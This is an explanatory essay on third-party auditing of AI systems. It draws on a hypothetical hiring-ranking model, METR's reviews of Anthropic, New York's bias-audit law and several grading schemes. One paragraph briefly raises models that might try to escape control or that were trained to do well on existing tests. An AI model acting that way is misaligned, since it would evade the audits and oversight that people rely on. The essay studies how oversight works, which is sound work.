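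The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers why withholding bad results should sometimes fail. If everyone knows that a seller has a result and could prove it at no cost, buyers will take silence as a sign that the result is bad. Sellers with fairly good results therefore disclose them to avoid suspicion, which makes silence look worse, until only the worst results stay hidden.

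The argument is weaker when the seller may have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose the ranking system's developer has measured the shortlisting gap at each of 12 employers but hands over only eight results, citing customer confidentiality for the other four. Suppose also that 20 per cent of such results exceed the five-point limit, and that the developer withholds all of those and, for genuine reasons, a quarter of the rest. Of 100 results, it would withhold 20 bad ones and 20 good ones, so a withheld result would have a 50 per cent chance of being bad. If it had genuine reasons to withhold half of the good ones, the chance would fall to a third. The auditor can therefore infer less from silence when an innocent reason is more plausible, and can infer nothing if it doesn't know that the four results exist.

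The auditor should ask for a list of all the tests, then choose which results to see. The auditor should also check the list, for example against the 12 employers' own records, because developers can leave material out by accident, as Anthropic did with the missed transcripts it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The same applies to interviews. Volunteers who answer an employer's call may be unusually content or unhappy, so it was valuable that METR could also approach others.

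When a developer has to keep something secret, the auditor can at least report that it is missing. In August 2025, when Anthropic shared the draft of its first report, it asked METR to comment on the scope of the redactions, their justification, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they were material to any disagreement. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that the rest of the text was intact. METR also recommended a public summary of one redacted point that mattered to its conclusion, and Anthropic added some of the information. In November 2026, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret.

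A veto is more serious than a redaction, because if a company can block unfavourable reviews, the published ones are a selected sample. Anthropic had a veto over the reviews of March and October 2026. During the March review, however, it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to allow the company only redactions.

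With re-performance, the auditor doesn't have to rely on results the developer selected, because the auditor can rerun the fairness test at an employer the auditor chooses. But the auditor can only repeat tests that somebody has thought of, and may need the developer's help to run them.

If the developer won't let the auditor run the model, cryptography can supply some of the missing assurance. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, like the one Kroll and colleagues proposed for a ranking rule. The auditor then chooses the test applications. The developer runs them and returns the ranks with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced those ranks from those applications. Employers then check that the model they use matches the same commitment. The steps must happen in this order, and the auditor must choose the applications. A developer that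 chose them could prove the results of 100 runs and show only the best, and each proof would be valid.

Such proofs take far more computing than the run itself. That might be acceptable for a small ranking model but is a serious obstacle for a large language model. Signed evidence from the hardware takes less computing but requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. With either method, the auditor learns about a particular run but still has to find out what else the developer ran.

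### The White House accord and state laws

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the largest developers in the United States (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to appoint outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies will also form internal safety teams. The deadline implements September's voluntary White House accord. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before some of the criteria are settled.

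State law has mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, but as signed it does not require them to commission an audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

A New York City law is closer to the ranking system. Since July 2023, the city has required employers who use automated tools to screen job candidates to have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether it covers their tools. An employer with an embarrassing result can therefore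 stay silent at little risk, and the economists' argument fails in that situation.

People who want AI companies to be more accountable disagree about whether auditing is the right next step. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a system would try to escape control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on existing tests. On this view, researchers need to see the evidence themselves before they can develop standards worth auditing against.

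Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that much of the evidence can't be public because many details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. They also say outsiders have good reason to distrust companies that check their own work. They accept that auditors can become dependent on the companies that pay them, so they call for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and new ways of paying for audits.

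METR's November assessment partly supports each side. METR needed access to describe how much of the important evidence was not public. But other researchers can't test METR's reasoning because the evidence is redacted, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra is probably right that an audit can't replace open evidence where the science is this unsettled. That objection is much weaker for the ranking system, where the claims are about counts and dates and an auditor can state in advance what would refute them.

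The ranking system's developer is not a party to the accord, so an employer that wants an audit has to secure access through the purchase contract. It should negotiate this access before signing, while the developer still wants the sale. The most valuable clauses would let the auditor choose the samples, interview staff without a manager present and publish a list of what the developer refused to provide.

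## How do auditors get from items of evidence to a verdict?

The auditor of the ranking system now has mixed evidence. The accuracy figure held up when checked, the recruiters' log contradicts the written procedure, and the records of some reviews have disappeared. An employer deciding whether to keep using version 3.2 still wants a conclusion. The auditor can reach one by averaging grades, setting a minimum for each criterion, testing claims one at a time or building an argument. These methods can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence.

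### Averaging the grades

Hauschke and Hildebrandt convert the grades in VDE SPEC 90012 into numbers, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G, so lower is better. The assessor averages the scores of all the indicators under a criterion, rounds to the nearest whole number and converts the result back into a letter. A half rounds up to the worse grade, so an A and a B make a B. The assessor then averages the criteria in the same way to grade the value.

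One accountability criterion has four indicators: logs of data collection, logs of training, traceability of the system's components, and monitoring of systems that keep learning in use. Version 3.2 does not learn in use, but a hypothetical version 4.0 does, adjusting itself to recruiters' decisions. Its developer earns an A for each kind of log, a B for traceability, and a G for monitoring, because the developer does none.

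(0 + 0 + 1 + 6) / 4 = 1.75, which rounds to 2, a C

Version 4.0 could gradually learn to reject everyone over 50 without anyone noticing, and the criterion would still get a C. If the other two accountability criteria both have an A, the value as a whole gets a B, since (2 + 0 + 0) / 3 rounds to 1.

A single bad grade affects the result even less when a criterion has more indicators. The criterion on fairness during development has seven, including whether the developer has analysed its data for harmful bias. A developer with a G on that indicator and an A on the other six would get a B, because the average is 6/7 of a grade below A, which rounds to one grade.

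Averaging makes sense when a strength in one area can compensate for a weakness in another, but excellent training logs can't replace missing monitoring. Averaging also assumes that the step from A to B matters as much as the step from F to G, although the letters only rank the levels.

The specification lets assessors leave out indicators that do not apply to a product, and this choice can affect the result as much as the grades do. For version 3.2, leaving out the indicator for monitoring learning systems gives an average of (0 + 0 + 1) / 3, which rounds to 0, an A. An auditor should therefore ask for the reason behind every omission.

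### Anchors and minimum grades

Hauschke and Hildebrandt provide two exceptions to averaging. One is the negative anchor, an indicator that a system must satisfy at least partly. If that indicator gets a G, the whole criterion gets a G. If monitoring were a negative anchor, version 4.0 would get a G instead of a C. With an F on monitoring, it would still get a C, because (0 + 0 + 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2.

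A positive anchor is an indicator that is sufficient by itself, so an A on it gives the whole criterion an A. The specification uses one for the protection of personal data. If the developer can justify its statement that the dataset contains no personal data, the criterion gets an A even if the other two indicators, on extracting personal data and preventing attacks, get poor grades. Without the anchor, an A and two Gs would average to an E. The exception is sensible because nobody can extract personal data that the dataset never contained, but the whole criterion then depends on one justification, which the auditor should check with particular care.

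The specification is stricter about components. If four of a system's datasets get an A for documented origin and a fifth gets a G, the indicator gets a G. An average would give a B. It is hard to see why one badly documented dataset should count in full when a missing safeguard counts for only a quarter.

The MISSION KI standard sets a minimum rating for each criterion. According to the OECD's catalogue entry, a criterion with a high protection need requires an A on a scale from A to D, and the system passes only if every criterion reaches its required level. A strong result on transparency therefore cannot make up for a weak one on human oversight. Within a criterion, however, strong observables could still offset a weak one, depending on how the assessor combines them.

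The company usually does the protection needs analysis itself. If it rates the need for human oversight as moderate instead of high, it makes the test easier before grading starts. The auditor should read this analysis first and check that it predates the grades.

A pass means the documented measures appear appropriate for the identified needs. The standard does not quantify the remaining risk. Even if version 3.2 passed every criterion, the employer would not learn from the pass that the system had missed 284 of the 1,200 people employers interviewed in the test.

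### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao and colleagues use three verdicts instead of grades, and apply them to claims that every action of some kind met a stated policy, such as the claim about external emails. A claim is contradicted if the records establish a single violation, and supported if the evidence covers every relevant action and each one conforms. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record. As in the email case, a missing entry contradicts a claim only if the log that should hold it is complete.

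An auditor can use the same three words for other claims about the ranking system, as long as the decision rule for each is clear in advance.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter looked at every application below the cut-off before the rejection, January to June | At one employer, 150 reviews came more than a day after the email | Contradicted |
| The datasheet lists every step that removed applications | A script that the datasheet omits removed 29,000 | Contradicted |
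| The shortlisting gap on the 4,000 test applications is at most five points | The raw outputs give four points | Supported |
| The gap among future applicants will be at most five points | Four points, with a margin of error of 6.3 | Undecidable without a larger test |
| All 200,000 applications came from the 12 named employers | Three employers have confirmed their share | Undecidable without the other nine |

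These verdicts are more useful to the employer than a C for accountability because they show what went wrong and what to ask for next. But they do not show how serious a failure is. One late review would contradict the first claim just as 150 do, so the auditor should also report the number of late reviews.

A claim that allows some failures is less easily contradicted, but the verdict can depend on how a term is defined. Suppose the employer claims only that recruiters reviewed at least 95 per cent of the 6,000 rejected applications in time. The log contains 5,720 timely reviews, or 95.3 per cent, which supports the claim. However, a recruiter logged 240 of those with a single click on a whole list. If the recruiter never opened these applications, the claim is contradicted, because the true share cannot exceed 93.5 per cent even if every missing review and every review less than a day late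 was in fact on time. If the software does not record which applications recruiters open, the claim is undecidable. The auditor and the employer should agree on what counts as a review before either has seen these figures.

Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method. They propose testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict or wrongly report a violation.

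### Listing the doubts

Sometimes the employer wants to rely on a broader claim that no single record can settle. An assurance case supports such a claim by extending the structured argument of a safety case to other properties, such as fairness or human oversight. A careful author also lists the known reasons to doubt the argument and answers each one.

Suppose that on 1 July the developer changes the software so that it blocks a rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. The developer now claims that applicants whom the system ranks low get meaningful human review. At the end of July, the list of doubts might look like this:

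| Doubt | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters may open applications without reading them | They identified 17 of 20 strong applications that the employer had placed among the low-ranked ones | Mostly answered |
| Recruiters may reject people by telephone | The auditor traced every low-ranked applicant in July and found no such case | Answered for July |
| An administrator may switch off the block | The employer checks the settings file's fingerprint every night | Answered while the checks continue |
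| Recruiters may cut corners in the busy autumn season | None yet | Open |

A reader can disagree with one answer without rejecting the whole case. An employer that hires mostly in autumn might reasonably wait until the last doubt is resolved, while another might accept the case now.

The list contains only doubts that somebody thought of. An assurance case written before the auditor read the script would have looked complete without mentioning employment gaps. The auditor should add doubts and ask recruiters and rejected applicants for more. No agreed rule says how many open doubts are too many, so the final step is a matter of judgement.

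### When the procedure and the log disagree

The methods differ most when the evidence conflicts. For example, a written procedure for human review might deserve the best grade, while the log proves that recruiters often skipped the review.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Averaging, with one indicator for the procedure and one for its operation | An A and a G give a D |
| Minimum grade, with a high protection need | Fail, unless the criterion still gets an A overall |
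| Three verdicts | "A procedure exists" is supported, and "recruiters always followed it" is contradicted |
| Assurance case | The developer has to answer the doubt, narrow the claim or withdraw it |

The D is the least informative result, because a mediocre procedure that recruiters followed fairly often could also get a D. The three verdicts preserve the most information. They also show that the documents do not conflict, since the procedure is evidence of what the developer intended and the log is evidence of what recruiters did.

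Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, likewise treat the quality of a process and the quality of its outcomes as complementary but incomplete evidence. They interview the people involved and analyse the data, models and test results. They then assess their findings against a maturity matrix, a table of good practice for each stage of the life cycle, and recommend improvements in a report. They tried this on tools for tagging business documents and allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts, so the evidence that it works is still early. They do not claim to have shown that better processes cause better outcomes.

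Separating the two kinds of finding helps the auditor recommend the right fix. If recruiters skip a sound procedure, rewriting it will achieve little. If they review every application carefully but have no written procedure, the results may be good now but could change when new staff take over.

Other conflicts are real. For example, the shortlisting gap is seven points in the February minutes but four in the model card. Averaging them would give 5.5, a figure that no test produced. If the outputs of the February test no longer exist, the auditor can still confirm the model card's figure for the test it came from, but should report that the disagreement remains unexplained.

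### Missing reports in New York

New York City's experience with Local Law 144 shows how little an auditor may be able to conclude from a missing document. Employers must have a yearly bias audit and provide notices about the tool, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law sets no minimum result, and the rules largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

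Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. In October and November 2023, 155 students acting as job seekers searched for the reports, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They and the researchers also found 13 of the required notices, and only 11 employers had published both a report and a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report.

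The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the ranking system, and only one of them might need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives to a rank, so they cannot conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were breaking the law.

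The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that it does not apply, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have withheld the report, sent the notice by email, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Only some of these are breaches. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

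They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the correspondence revealed two more audit reports. So even a trained investigator's failure to find a report did not prove that none existed.

The published reports were probably not typical either. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios, which compare a group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, were below the four-fifths guideline. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below it, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. This is consistent with selective disclosure, though the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove it from their data.

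The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 examined how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. According to DLA Piper, the agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The 17 problems are unproven, but the gap between the two counts shows how much a verdict can depend on the reviewer's procedure.

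The city relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the test calls that auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

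A missing report would prove a breach only if the auditor knew that the law covered the employer and that the search would have found any published report. A public register of all covered employers and their reports would largely meet both conditions, but the city has none.

An employer can use its contract to avoid the same problem with the ranking system. If the contract requires a log entry for every review, a missing entry breaches the logging duty, even when nobody can tell whether the review happened. The contract can also specify that the auditor must count reviews missing from the log as failures when calculating the share done on time. That may be unfair to a recruiter who did the work while the software was down, but it gives whoever runs the log a good reason to keep it working.

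### When does a verdict lapse?

A verdict about a past period stays valid over time. If recruiters reviewed applications late between January and June, that is still true in December, but it is weak evidence about what they did in November. When an employer uses a verdict to predict the system's behaviour, the verdict can become invalid as soon as something relevant changes. Under the MISSION KI standard, a result applies to the assessed version, and the standard lists changes that end its validity. An auditor can do the same for each finding by stating which version it applies to and which changes would end its validity.

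| Change | Example | What the auditor has to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New version | The developer removes the rule about employment gaps and releases version 3.3 | Accuracy, the shortlisting gap and the datasheet |
| New setting | The developer raises the cut-off | The shortlisting gap and the recruiters' workload |
| New purpose | A hospital uses version 3.2 to recruit nurses | Whether the training data is suitable, accuracy and the shortlisting gap |
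| Drift | Applicants start writing their applications with AI tools | Accuracy and the shortlisting gap |

Findings about human review could still hold after version 3.3 is released if the recruiters' screen, their instructions and the number of applications below the cut-off stay the same. Repeating the whole audit after every release would waste money that the auditor could spend on rechecking the findings most likely to have changed.

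Drift is the easiest of these changes to miss, because nobody edits a file and every fingerprint still matches. The employer has to monitor the applications themselves, for example by comparing their length, wording and mix of jobs each month with those in the test data. It could also have recruiters assess a random sample without seeing the system's ranks, then check whether their assessments match the ranks as often as before.

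New York instead requires a bias audit from the past year. A fixed date is easy to enforce, but on its own it would let an employer rely on a March audit until the following March, even if the developer raised the cut-off in April. The ranking system's auditor should set both an expiry date for the verdict and a list of changes that would end it sooner. The purchase contract should require the developer to report those changes before they take effect.
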